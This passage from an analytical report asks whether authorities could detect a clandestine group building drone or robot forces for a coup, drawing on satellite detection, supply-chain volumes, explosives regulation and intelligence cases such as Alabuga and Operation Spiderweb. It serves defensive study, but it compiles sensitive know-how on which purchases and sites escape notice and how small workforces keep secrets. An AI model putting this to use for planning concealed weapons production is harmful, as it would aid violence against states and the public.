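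For a government trying to stop a coup, the speed of an alarm matters as much as its accuracy, but the published scores measure only accuracy. The scores also benefit from hindsight. Greenwell and colleagues gave their system 11 images for each judgement, spread over the three years before and the three years after. Crall and colleagues merged each satellite's images from a whole year into one before the first search. Some of Alabuga's later buildings went from bare ground to a finished shell in seven months, so a yearly image could arrive after the roof was on. More images might not raise the scores, because Greenwell and colleagues found that performance hardly changed between 5 and 15 images.

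Software trained to find one kind of change can also do badly on another. When Greenwell's team tested their system on a different set of images, where it had to mark all urban change, it scored 8 per cent. After brief retraining on the new images, it scored 43 per cent. Developers would need many examples of secret drone factories to retrain a system to find them, and they have very few.

Detecting construction doesn't help when a manufacturer uses an existing building. Neros moved into one in Los Angeles, and Unitree rents its floor space in Hangzhou. Even at Alabuga, construction of the first two halls started 20 months before Russia and Iran finalised the drone deal, so a system that detected all new construction would have shown only a new industrial building in an industrial park.

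Governments can do more with such alarms than outside researchers can, because they have records to compare the alarms with. *Research on satellite remote sensing-based intelligent monitoring technologies for new construction land* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes software that detects new construction in China, where inspectors already use it to enforce land law. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) notes that images show that the ground has changed, but only permits, zoning maps or plans can show whether the change was legal. A factory with a valid permit would pass this check regardless of what it made.

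Good construction records can also be hard to find. SMART's staff tried to locate sites using national databases of construction projects, but found them "often incomplete, unreliable, or inaccessible", so they searched years of old images in Google Earth by hand.

### Telling a weapons plant from a warehouse

Analysts who know where to look can learn a lot from the outside of a building. At Alabuga, CSIS noted several features that an ordinary factory would be unlikely to have. The table compares the dates of these features with 5 February 2023, when the Wall Street Journal named the city.

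| Feature | When images showed it | Months after the press named the city |
|---|---|---|
| Metal nets over the roofs, against drones | June to July 2023 | 4 to 5 |
| Covered walkway between the two halls | August 2023 | 6 |
| Complete security wall | September 2023 | 7 |
| Earth bank beside a storage yard | June 2025 | 28 |
| Earth-covered store, probably for explosives | September 2025 | 31 |

All five appeared after the city's name was public. Before that, the site looked like any other new factory.

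Analysts also rely partly on features that a plant's owner adds out of fear of attack. Two large buildings have stood just east of the drone halls since 2019, and for years CSIS saw no specific sign that they had anything to do with drones. In November 2025 Russia also started putting nets over their roofs, and CSIS then judged it more likely than not that the buildings were now significantly involved. Russia put up the nets because Ukraine was attacking the site, and a group that was not under attack would have less reason to install them.

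Explosives and test flights are harder to do without. The earth-covered store at Alabuga measures about 36 by 23 metres, so it would fill about eight pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. An analyst would need a much sharper image to recognise it, and a reason to order one. A combat jet like the Fury needs a runway, which is easy to see but also common, and a field used to test quadcopters looks like any other field.

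Researchers are trying to automate this step as well. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) turns SMART's data into 65,511 questions and answers about single images, to train a language model to describe construction sites. The goal is for the model to produce conclusions such as "this completed building is likely a data center", but the paper reports no results. A US national laboratory is trying to infer what a building is for from the light its materials reflect (*Hyperspectral material identification and inferred building purpose for built environment characterization*, 2025).

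Experience with SMART suggests that this will be difficult. Its organisers wanted to label many stages of construction, but people looking at the available images could not reliably tell them apart, so the organisers settled for four: no activity, site preparation, active construction and finished. A system that could recognise a factory would still have to tell a drone factory from one that makes vacuum cleaners, and the two may differ only on the inside.

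### How many flagged sites would be innocent

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. The number of false alarms depends on the base rate, meaning how common innocent sites that look the same are. One measure of this comes from SMART's larger data set, which contains more than 28,500 construction sites in 183,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Cambodia spread over 84 regions around the world. If these sites date from the same period as those in the main data set, January 2014 to August 2021, about 3,700 were started each year.

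Suppose one of those 3,700 is a secret weapons plant. A search that found every site and did nothing else would produce 3,699 innocent ones for each guilty one. So analysts screen the sites, looking for signs of weapons work. If P is the share of sites that are secret plants, s the chance that screening flags a secret plant, and f the chance that it flags an innocent site, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a flagged site is guilty:

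chance = sP ÷ (sP + f(1 − P))

If screening caught a secret plant 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites, it would flag about 37 innocent sites, and a flagged site would have a 2.4 per cent chance of being the plant. Nobody has published a test of such screening, so these rates are guesses, and generous ones. For a flagged site to have an even chance of being the plant, screening would have to wrongly flag only about one in 4,100 innocent sites.

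Plant size changes the result a great deal. A reasonable working estimate, based on judgement rather than a survey, is that the United States builds 30 million square metres of new factories and warehouses a year. A plant of 10,000 square metres would be 0.03 per cent of that, and one of 100,000 square metres 0.3 per cent. If a third of the new floor space were in buildings of the smaller size and another third in buildings of the larger size, there would be about 1,000 of the smaller buildings and 100 of the larger ones each year.

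| Where analysts look | Sites to screen | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heavy construction started in a year in SMART's 84 regions | 3,700 | 37 | 2.4% |
| New US industrial buildings of about 10,000 m² | 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| New US industrial buildings of about 100,000 m² | 100 | 1 | 48% |
| One industrial park, after a tip names it | 82 | 0.8 | 53% |

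The last row uses the number of businesses and other facilities that CSIS counted in the Alabuga zone in late 2021. A tip that names the park improves the odds about as much as knowing that the plant is very large. Real screening would do worse than the table suggests, as the inconclusive search of the Alabuga zone in February 2023 showed.

The table also assumes that the search finds every site. If software found only 43 per cent of them, it would miss the plant more often than not, and its list would also include places where nobody was building anything.

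A government can also inspect buildings in person. If an inspector could visit one site a day, checking all 100 of the largest new buildings would take one person about five months, and checking the 1,000 smaller ones would take four people one year. That is a small staff for a state that has the legal power to enter and a reason to look. Inspections would work best against a plant already assembling drones, and would be less useful against a legal robot factory that had not yet switched to weapons, because the inspector would find only legal robots.

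A small workshop in an existing building would be harder to find by satellite. At 1,000 square metres, it would take up about one nine-millionth of American commercial floor space, and analysts would have no new construction to guide their search.

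## Parts and materials that customs and regulators can see

A workshop too small for satellite analysts to notice still has to buy motors, battery cells, computers and explosives, and sellers, carriers and customs offices all keep records. A purchase stands out if it is a large share of the trade in that item, or if the buyer has no ordinary use for the item.

### Ten thousand small drones

An FPV drone has a carbon-fibre frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, radio equipment and a flight controller, the small computer that keeps it level. The motors contain permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, which are much stronger for their weight than other types. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* gives a figure of 5 to 15 grams of magnet per small motor, so the 40,000 motors in 10,000 drones would contain 200 to 600 kilograms. *Project Swarm*, from the American magnet maker MP Materials,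 gives 50 grams per drone, or 500 kilograms in all.

China made about 300,000 tonnes of these magnets in 2024, according to Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a study of Ukraine's drone supplies. The whole force would need about two millionths of that. Electric-car motors took 37,000 tonnes of rare earths in the same year, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *How many rare earths are needed to produce EV motors?* Rare earths make up roughly 30 per cent of a magnet's weight, so electric-car motors took as much rare earth every two minutes as the 10,000 drones would need.

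The other parts are just as easy to overlook. The batteries, at 0.2 kWh each, would together hold as much energy as those of 33 electric cars. The Ukrainian firm Wild Hornets builds its packs from a Samsung cell that stores about 18 watt-hours. The force would need about 110,000 of these cells, or 0.2 per cent of the 55.9 million lithium-ion cells and packs that Ukraine imported in 2024. Motor-G, a Ukrainian manufacturer, could make the 40,000 motors in about 12 days. A supplier would notice an order of that size, but it would not show in national trade figures.

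Chips are harder still to follow. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, explains that many flight controllers use a general-purpose processor from the European firm STMicroelectronics that also goes into many civilian products. He cites a US survey in which 44 per cent of companies could not tell whether their own products contained chips from Chinese foundries. An investigator will struggle to trace a particular batch of chips when even honest buyers do not know where theirs come from.

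A customs category for drone parts can miss many of them. In 2024 Ukrainian customs recorded $135 million of imported drone components, and Ukraine made 2.2 million drones, which works out to about $60 of imports per drone. Even a cheap FPV drone costs several hundred dollars, and Ukrainian makers relied heavily on foreign parts, so many of those parts probably entered under general headings such as batteries and motors. Importers had no reason to hide the parts, because Ukraine had exempted finished drone components from duty. At $60 each, the parts for 10,000 drones would equal less than two days of Ukraine's recorded drone-component imports.

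### Sixty thousand long-range drones a year

The engine is the most conspicuous purchase for a propeller-driven strike drone. In *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, Frontelligence traced the Geran-2's engine to Limbach Aircraft Engine, a Chinese company that sells it through intermediaries. The 37-kilowatt piston engine weighs about 16 kilograms, so 60,000 would weigh nearly 1,000 tonnes, a trivial amount in the engine trade as a whole. But the world's factories build only a few thousand light piston aeroplanes a year, so no civilian customer buys aircraft engines of this type in such numbers.

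The Russian factory that makes the Garpiya uses the same kind of engine. It planned to make more than 6,000 drones in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, according to documents seen by Reuters and cited in Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* (2025). A group making 60,000 a year would need about ten times as many engines. In June 2025 Limbach started designing a new industrial park of 108,000 square metres, almost as large as Alabuga's four assembly halls. The park may not be mainly for Russian orders, but it suggests that a buyer on this scale could not rely on a supplier's spare capacity.

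Carbon fibre is less distinctive. A Geran-2 weighs about 200 kilograms. If a quarter of that were carbon fibre, which is probably an overestimate, building 60,000 drones a year would require 3,000 tonnes. World demand is somewhat above 100,000 tonnes a year, so the force would account for up to 3 per cent of it. Drones with plywood airframes, like Fire Point's, would need far less.

Trade records are a misleading guide to drone production at Alabuga. Between March 2022 and January 2025, a carbon-fibre plant there imported about 3,000 tonnes of yarn from China, and Frontelligence describes the plant as the main supplier of raw materials for the Shahed project. Alabuga made roughly 8,500 Geran-2s from the start of 2023 to September 2024, going by the figures in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant* (2024). If all the yarn had gone into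 those drones, each would contain about 350 kilograms of it, much more than a whole drone weighs. Most of the yarn must have gone into other products, stock or waste. An analyst who estimated drone production from the yarn imports would have overestimated it by a factor of seven or more.

### One hundred thousand ground robots

A humanoid robot needs far more magnet material than a drone because it has a motor in nearly every joint. Adamas Intelligence's *First US humanoid pure-play IPO readied, Germany's Neura raises $1.4B* estimates that 10,000 humanoids, each with 30 to 40 joints, would use more than 30 tonnes of magnets in total. Argus Media gives a figure of 3.5 to 4 kilograms per robot. An army of 100,000 humanoids would therefore need 300 to 400 tonnes, although smaller robots, such as many of Unitree's, would need less.

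This is only about 0.1 per cent of China's output, but a much larger share of output elsewhere. Tollast expected Europe to make 2,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, so the robots would take 15 to 20 per cent of that. The United States made almost none in 2024. Adamas thinks current robot programmes could need nearly 1,000 tonnes a year by 2028. A secret buyer would add a third or more to that demand, and magnet makers would know who it was.

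| Purchase | 10,000 small drones | 60,000 long-range drones a year | 100,000 humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 40,000 | few | 3 to 4 million |
| Magnets | 0.2 to 0.6 t, or 0.0002% of China's yearly output at most | little | 300 to 400 t, or 0.1% of China's output and 15 to 20% of Europe's |
| Batteries | 10 t, as much as 33 electric cars | little | 1,000 t, as much as 3,300 electric cars |
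| Carbon fibre | 2.5 t, or 0.003% of world demand | up to 3,000 t, or 3% of world demand | – |
| Piston engines | none | 1,000 t, ten times the Garpiya factory's plan for 2025 | none |

The battery weights are based on 5 kilograms per kWh, with 2 kWh in each humanoid and 60 kWh in each car. The carbon fibre estimate for small drones is based on a 250-gram frame. These are round working figures, but several could be off by a factor of two without changing which purchases stand out.

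### The view from China

China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for small multirotor drones and their parts, according to Tollast, and makes roughly 90 per cent of the strongest type of magnet. One expert told Tollast that non-Chinese magnets for drones would cost ten times as much. A group that avoided Chinese suppliers would also be buying in a smaller market, where its orders would be a larger share of the total.

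Chinese companies and officials may therefore know more about a Western drone maker's purchases than the drone maker's own government does. China showed this in October 2024, when it imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio after Skydio won a contract from Taiwan's government. Skydio had spent years building a supply chain outside China, according to RFE/RL, but it still depended on Chinese batteries and had to ration them to its customers, including the US military. A government that can single out one customer could also notice a suspicious one, though it might not want to warn a rival country.

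Beijing has tightened its controls on drone parts several times:

| Date | New control |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Ban on exporting long-range drones over 7 kg to Russia and Ukraine |
| September 2023 | Licences for some drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment |
| September 2024 | Restrictions on parts including motors, frames, flight controllers and radio modules |
| April 2025 | Licences for several rare earths and some magnets |
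| June 2026 | More detailed customs declarations for drones and their parts |

The controls raised the price of parts and slowed deliveries. By February 2024 the price of some flight controllers had tripled. In the Snake Island Institute's survey of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers, 12 reported delays in deliveries from China. Rare-earth licensing held up magnet shipments by weeks. *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US* reports that in 2026 China also began stricter checks on American buyers, covering the purpose of the equipment and whether it could have a military use.

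But Ukraine's drone output kept rising, and in 2026 Alabuga was receiving 3,000 Chinese jet engines a month. China's share of Ukraine's recorded component imports fell from nearly 90 per cent in early 2024 to 38 per cent in the first half of 2025, yet 29 of the 30 surveyed companies still imported mainly from China. Nieczypor and Matuszak point out that most of Ukraine's drone imports pass through third countries, and Poland's drone exports to Ukraine grew from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. Some of the apparent shift away from China was therefore probably Chinese goods arriving by another route.

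Frontelligence found another weakness in the 2024 rules, which banned exports of drone engines above 16 kilowatts, less than half the power of the Geran-2's engine. The rules' list of tariff codes omitted some that exporters use for such engines. Rules like these also do little about a buyer who buys the factory. The founder of TAF Drones was negotiating to buy the full output of a Chinese motor plant when Russian buyers bought the plant itself.

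### What trade records have exposed

Investigators have used customs data to name many of the companies that supply Russia's drone makers. In December 2024 CNN reported that 34 Chinese companies were supplying Alabuga. The Snake Island Institute cites a later count of 97 Chinese suppliers, which sold at least $67 million of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone companies in 2023 and 2024. Investigators have also identified Russian intermediaries from these records. One of them, Drake, bought goods for Alabuga but had registered in 2019 as a manufacturer of farm and forestry machinery, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Company Drake Procurements for JSC Alabuga*.

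Most of these discoveries came long after the trade began.

| Item | First shipment or production | Public account of the link to Russian drones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium parts from Suzhou Ecod | August 2024 | July 2025, from markings in a downed drone | 11 months |
| Satellite antennas from Harxon | August 2024 | August 2025 or later, in Frontelligence's report | at least 12 months |
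| Alabuga's Chinese suppliers as a group | July 2023 | December 2024, in CNN's report | 17 months |
| Small engines for Gerbera decoys | December 2022 | July 2025, from an engine in a downed drone | 31 months |
| Carbon-fibre yarn | March 2022 | August 2025 or later, in Frontelligence's report | at least 41 months |

Governments may have known some of this earlier and kept quiet. The yarn imports began eight months before Russia and Iran finalised their drone deal, so nobody could have seen the first shipments, which were ordinary supplies for a carbon-fibre plant, as a warning. Press reports of the deal came two years before CNN's list of suppliers, so in Alabuga's case trade records only added the suppliers' names.

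Two of the links in the table became public after Ukraine recovered parts from drones that Russia had launched. A group preparing a coup would leave no wreckage until the coup had started, so analysts would have to recognise its purchases without knowing what the finished machine looked like.

The antennas are a better example of a warning that did not need wreckage. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found in customs data that Harxon had shipped more than 300 kilograms of navigation antennas, worth over $1 million, to a company in Yelabuga within two months. The shipment was small, but it stood out because Yelabuga was not known for making consumer electronics that use satellite navigation. Nordsint, an investigative group, later spoke to Harxon's staff while posing as a Russian military contractor. According to Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026), the staff openly admitted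 working with the drone factory, which confirmed what the antennas were for.

Machinery can give earlier notice than parts, since a factory needs it before it can produce anything. The Insider used customs data to trace Russian imports of machines that wind the coils of drone motors. Other official filings can also help. In October 2024 a company at Alabuga filed the declarations it needed to install a Chinese metal-casting line and a heat-treatment line, and another for equipment to make an Iranian navigation system. The casting and heat-treatment lines would suit a car-parts factory, but the navigation equipment is hard to explain as civilian.

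The records are far from complete. About $14.5 million of the $67 million went to companies making Iranian-style drones at Alabuga. That is $1,700 for each of the same 8,500 Geran-2s, or 2 per cent of the $80,000 it cost to make one. Frontelligence thinks the programme depends almost entirely on Chinese parts, so most of them must be missing from the records. The yarn alone cost $21.4 million, although that figure starts in 2022 and includes yarn for other uses.

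Databases usually list the freight forwarder, not the company that made or sold the goods, as Nordsint's *Gone Fishing* (2026) explains. Entries can also contradict each other. Frontelligence gives two values, $91,171 and $980,270, for what seems to be the same consignment of 7,800 batteries. It also says that the United States sanctioned a nonexistent Russian company in December 2023.

A government checking its own ports would have better data than these investigators, who had to work from leaks and commercial databases. It could see each declaration on the day of arrival, identify the real importer and demand the contract. The long gaps in the table are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can learn about Russia than of what a well-run customs service could find at home, if it had a reason to look.

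### Explosives

Unlike motors and batteries, explosives require legal permission to buy in any quantity. In the United States, federal law requires a licence or permit to buy them and background checks on the people who handle them. Owners must keep them in approved storage at set distances from houses and roads. They must also record what goes in and out, tell the local fire authority when storage begins, and report any theft or loss within 24 hours. Federal inspectors must visit at least once every three years. In the European Union, civil explosives carry unique identification codes, and moving them between member states needs official approval.

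If each small drone carried about one kilogram of explosive, 10,000 of them would need about 10 tonnes. A large quarry can use that much in a single blast, and it is too little to stand out in American consumption, which is well over a million tonnes a year. But unlike a quarry, a robot company has no obvious use for explosives, so regulators would question its application for any amount.

The long-range force would need far more explosive. At 50 kilograms each, 60,000 drones a year would carry 3,000 tonnes, and at the Geran-2's maximum warhead weight of 90 kilograms the total could reach 5,400 tonnes. Nearly all industrial explosive is a bulk mixture for mining, while warheads generally use military explosives, which only a few factories make. Poland's Nitro-Chem, one of the largest makers of TNT in the NATO alliance, produces roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. Its usual customers are governments,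 so they would notice a private buyer who wanted 3,000 tonnes or more.

These rules depend on inspectors and honest paperwork. Inspections can be three years apart, longer than Alabuga took to go from its deal with Iran to mass production. Storage can also be hard to see. The earth-covered store that CSIS noticed at Alabuga appeared two years after regular production began, so Russia presumably kept or fitted the warheads elsewhere until then. Theft reports would help only if someone noticed the loss, although a theft of 10 tonnes would be hard to miss.

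Ground robots would need guns and ammunition instead. At 300 rounds each, 100,000 robots would need 30 million rounds, or about 360 tonnes. American shooters buy billions of rounds a year, so a purchase of that size would attract little notice in the United States. It would be much harder to explain in countries that license every gun and limit how much ammunition an owner may hold.

### When the importer breaks no law

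Most of the evidence on trade records comes from countries under sanctions, where a shipment of engines can itself be an offence. Investigators search for these shipments, banks block payments, and each company caught leads to others. Customs officers collect duty and stop banned goods, so a domestic company that legally imports the same engines and declares them accurately commits no offence for them to find.

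Rising legal demand would also hide a small force's purchases. The US Army's SkyFoundry programme plans to acquire at least a million drones over two or three years and to make more than 10,000 a month by late 2026, according to S&P Global. At MP Materials' figure of 50 grams per drone, a million drones need 50 tonnes of magnets, a hundred times as much as Davidson's 10,000 drones. In 2026, American magnet makers were already looking for more rare earths to supply drone companies.

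Davidson's secret group has an even better explanation for importing magnets, battery cells, chips and winding machines, because its factories officially make industrial robots. Propeller motors would be harder to explain, and explosives harder still. A defence contractor preparing for breakout could explain all of these, since it would already have explosives licences and a government customer expecting weapons.

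Officials could still compare what a company buys with what it sells, as tax auditors do when they look for undeclared sales. If a company kept 100,000 humanoids for itself, its accounts would show 300 to 400 tonnes of magnets that it had bought but not sold in any product. The company could say that the robots were working in its own plants, but an inspector could check this by counting them. By contrast, 10,000 small drones would contain only half a tonne of magnets, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary scrap and spare parts.

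## What intelligence services have found and missed

Customs records help officials who already have a reason to look, and intelligence services can supply that reason by recruiting an insider, intercepting a call or stealing a document. Intelligence services learned of the Alabuga drone deal about two weeks after Russia and Iran finalised it. Four other cases ended in very different ways.

| Case | What the group hid | People involved | How long | What gave it away | Outcome |
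|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, Iran | A plant for 3,000 centrifuges | – | 27 to 39 months from the start of construction to public disclosure | Intelligence on a country already under suspicion | Exposed while still unfinished, completed anyway, bombed in 2025 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | A nerve-agent plant and rifle production | More than 1,000 in its compounds, far fewer making weapons | About 5 years | Fumes, victims and a kidnapping | 13 dead on the Tokyo underground, then mass arrests |
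| Operation Spiderweb, Russia | About 150 small drones | A couple running a haulage firm, other agents, drivers | More than 18 months of preparation | Nothing before the attack | At least 12 aircraft damaged |
| Israel's drones in Iran | Hundreds of small drones | Agents inside Iran, number not public | Months, or years including planning | Nothing before the attack | Missile launchers and air defences hit |

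### Fordow

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near the city of Qom. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that work began between June 2006 and June 2007. On 21 September 2009 Iran admitted the plant's existence to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain, whose intelligence services already knew about the site, announced it publicly.

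American intelligence agencies had expected to find a secret enrichment plant in Iran. The country's main plant, at Natanz, was already under inspection, so a secret bomb project would have needed another. An American official explained this reasoning to reporters and added, "And not surprisingly, we found one," according to Courthouse News.

Fordow's size was a clue to its purpose. Iran designed Natanz for 54,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, enough to refuel a power reactor regularly. Fordow had room for 3,000, far too few for a reactor, but the U.S. government said in a question-and-answer sheet that they could produce about one weapon's worth of uranium a year. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009), however, calculated that at the speed Iran's centrifuges were then working, 3,000 of them would need two years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb and ten years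 for a minimum arsenal of five.

The services still appear to have missed the site's original purpose. Iran had planned it, under the name Al Ghadir, for an earlier nuclear weapons programme called the Amad Plan. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, found this in documents that Israel had seized from an Iranian archive early in 2018. As far as FDD could determine, neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA knew it until the seizure, more than eight years after the site became public.

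Iran finished the Fordow uranium enrichment plant even after it was exposed. The United States bombed the plant in June 2025, and two scientists at the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the strike had probably destroyed it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant*.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that expected the end of the world, is the closest case of a private group building weapons to use against its own state. In the mid-1990s it had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan, including scientists and engineers. It tried biological weapons first. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* describes attacks in 1990 on targets that included the Imperial Palace and the parliament. The toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the group released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Residents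 complained of the smell and some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt.

That year Aum also started making nerve agents. Crime Library's *False Prophet*, a popular account and a weak source, puts the cost of its plant at $10 million, which would be about twice what 10,000 FPV drones cost at the Ukrainian price. It also says the leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered 70 tons of sarin, but the group never made more than a tiny fraction of that. By the usual account, Aum also planned to make about 1,000 copies of a Russian assault rifle and had completed one when the police closed in.

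On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

The police had already received several warnings. In June 1994 Aum killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto, and investigators at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. Soon afterwards people living near Aum's main compound complained of fumes, and police found traces of a sarin by-product in the soil. But they were wary of investigating a registered religion and prepared large raids only after members kidnapped a man in Tokyo in February 1995. Aum attacked the Tokyo subway two days before the raids began.

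Aum's own violence exposed it, and a more disciplined group would have given the police fewer chances. Nobody found Aum through its buildings, electricity use or imports. CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, looked at how the group developed its weapons. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says the researchers interviewed key members, some of them on death row, and it treats the biological programme as a failure. Aum's lack of skill limited the damage more than the police did. A group with expert AI advice might not have that problem, so Aum's failures are weak evidence that such a group would fail, and the five years that passed before the raids are more worrying.

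### Two strikes from inside the target country

Ukraine and Israel each hid drones inside a hostile country in 2025 and used them within two weeks of each other. Ukraine carried out Operation Spiderweb on 1 June. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025*, the operation took more than a year and a half to prepare, and 117 FPV drones attacked four Russian airfields at the same time and destroyed 41 aircraft.

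The damage was probably smaller. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that Ukrainian officials elsewhere said the attack hit 41 aircraft and destroyed 12 of them, and that satellite images analysed by the Washington Post showed at least 12 damaged. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Russia acknowledged damage to several aircraft but disputed the extent. Even 12 damaged aircraft would be a major result for drones of this kind, because the targets were long-range bombers and radar aircraft.

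Russia's security services did not find the drones before Ukraine used them to attack Russian military aircraft. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Zelensky hails Ukraine’s ‘brilliant operation’ to destroy over 40 Russian military aircraft* (2025) reported President Zelensky's claim that Ukraine had prepared part of the operation right next to a regional headquarters of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, though he had good reason to embarrass the agency.

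Ukraine had brought in around 150 drones for Spiderweb, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. The operation did not go entirely to plan. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that a fifth airbase was a target, but that the munitions exploded on the way there. Forces News describes what may be the same event, in which a driver reported electrical trouble, stopped answering calls, and turned out to have died in a fire and explosion.

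If the 150 drones travelled in five loads of 30, one load in five was lost. Moving Davidson's 10,000 drones the same way would take about 330 loads, and at that rate about 66 would blow up. A group with a workshop near the capital would have shorter journeys and probably far fewer accidents. But a single explosion would bring investigators, who might trace the load to the workshop.

Before Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, its foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had reportedly spent months bringing parts for hundreds of quadcopters into the country, according to FDD's *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025). Ynet's *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals* quotes officials who said the whole operation took years to prepare. Drones from a base near Tehran attacked ballistic missile launchers, and weapons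 hidden elsewhere in Iran attacked air defences so Israeli pilots could fly more safely, according to Washington Examiner's *How Israel launched strikes on Iran from secret base within nation’s borders*.

Most of this comes from Israeli officials, who were publicizing a success. The War Zone points out that the early account relied on one unnamed security source and gave few details. The hidden drones also only supplemented the air force. FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) credits the campaign to the air force, military intelligence and Mossad together, so the drones' own contribution is hard to separate.

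Both operations aimed to destroy particular targets within hours, and neither left a force behind to control a street or a ministry. By the earlier estimate, watching one place around the clock takes seven FPVs, so Spiderweb's 117 could have watched about 17 places.

The two strikes are good evidence that a few hundred small drones can escape the notice of a large security service that expects attacks. They are weaker evidence about whether a factory could be kept secret. Ukraine made its drones at home, where its own government protected the work. Israel seems to have had drones assembled inside Iran, but a production line like Vyrii's could make 300 in only 15 hours. Professional intelligence services also ran both operations, and their agents could escape to another country, whereas a private group would have no such refuge.

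### Kemp's cafeteria

The best-developed argument that a dangerous factory can be too small to detect concerns uranium. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out in 2014, and Milan (2025) quotes the central passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. Early enrichment took enormous industrial effort, and one plant used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. But a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit into a high-school cafeteria and could run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought it might cost as little as $20 million.

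A plant of that size gives distant observers very little to measure. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* concludes that centrifuges make a secret programme "enormously difficult" to detect. If states can also build the machines without foreign help, controls on technology will not be enough, and governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. That would be a big change, since most efforts to prevent their spread try to control access to technology, as MIT News noted when the article appeared.

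Small-scale drone production is similar to Kemp's plant. A diesel generator could also run the workshop for 10,000 FPVs, and assembling them takes fewer people than Kemp's plant needs.

An autonomous force resembles a nuclear programme less as it grows. A nuclear programme can stay small and still matter, because a single bomb would give a state great power to threaten others. A force of drones or robots gets its power from numbers, and a plant that made 100,000 humanoids a year would be far larger than a cafeteria.

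Replies to Kemp have mostly accepted his description of the plant and discussed what to do about it. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* agrees that remote detection is unlikely and that governments should rely more on influencing states' motives. That advice would be hard to apply to a private conspiracy. Analysts can study a state's rivals, wars and public statements for signs that it wants a bomb, but a handful of executives may keep their aims secret.

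In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, Kemp (2008) had earlier proposed that inspectors look elsewhere in the production chain, for the plants that turn uranium into the gas that centrifuges need, since these may release detectable particles into the air. For drones, the nearest equivalent would be to watch the supply of explosives.

Fordow also counts against Kemp's argument. The plant was much bigger than a cafeteria, but it was inside a mountain, and intelligence services still found it because they were already watching Iran closely. Kemp's argument is about what sensors can detect from a distance, so it doesn't rule out discovery through a defector or a stolen file.

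### How long people can keep a secret

In 2016 David Robert Grimes, a physicist at Oxford, tried to calculate how quickly insiders give a conspiracy away. In Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the chance that a secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

where N is the number of people who know the secret and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. Grimes estimated p from three real secrets that eventually came out, including the US government's mass surveillance of communications. His lowest estimate was about four in a million.

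His own example is the claim that climate change is a hoax. He counts 405,000 people in the wider scientific community, according to Grist's *Most conspiracy theories have one giant problem*. With p at four in a million, the chance that at least one of them talks in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.000004)^405,000, or about 0.80. L reaches 95 per cent when t × 0.80 equals 3, after roughly 3.7 years. If only the scientists who publish on climate are involved, the same calculation gives about 27 years. Both figures appear in Mother Jones' *This Chart Shows Why Your Conspiracy Theory Is Really Dumb*.

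The next table applies the formula to a small group and to workforces the size of Fire Point's and Alabuga's. The higher leak rate, one person in a thousand each year, is a guess at how often workers would leak a plot against their own government.

| People who know | Exposed within 3 years, p = 4 in a million | Exposed within 3 years, p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.04% | 8% |
| 3,700 | 4% | 95% |
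| 20,000 | 21% | 95% |

Thirty people could probably keep such a secret for three years at either rate. For the larger groups, the chance of exposure depends heavily on the leak rate, which nobody has measured for this kind of conspiracy. Grimes concluded that secrets shared by at least 1,000 people cannot be kept for long. But at his lowest rate, 1,000 people would have only a 4 per cent chance of exposure in ten years, so his conclusion depends on a higher rate.

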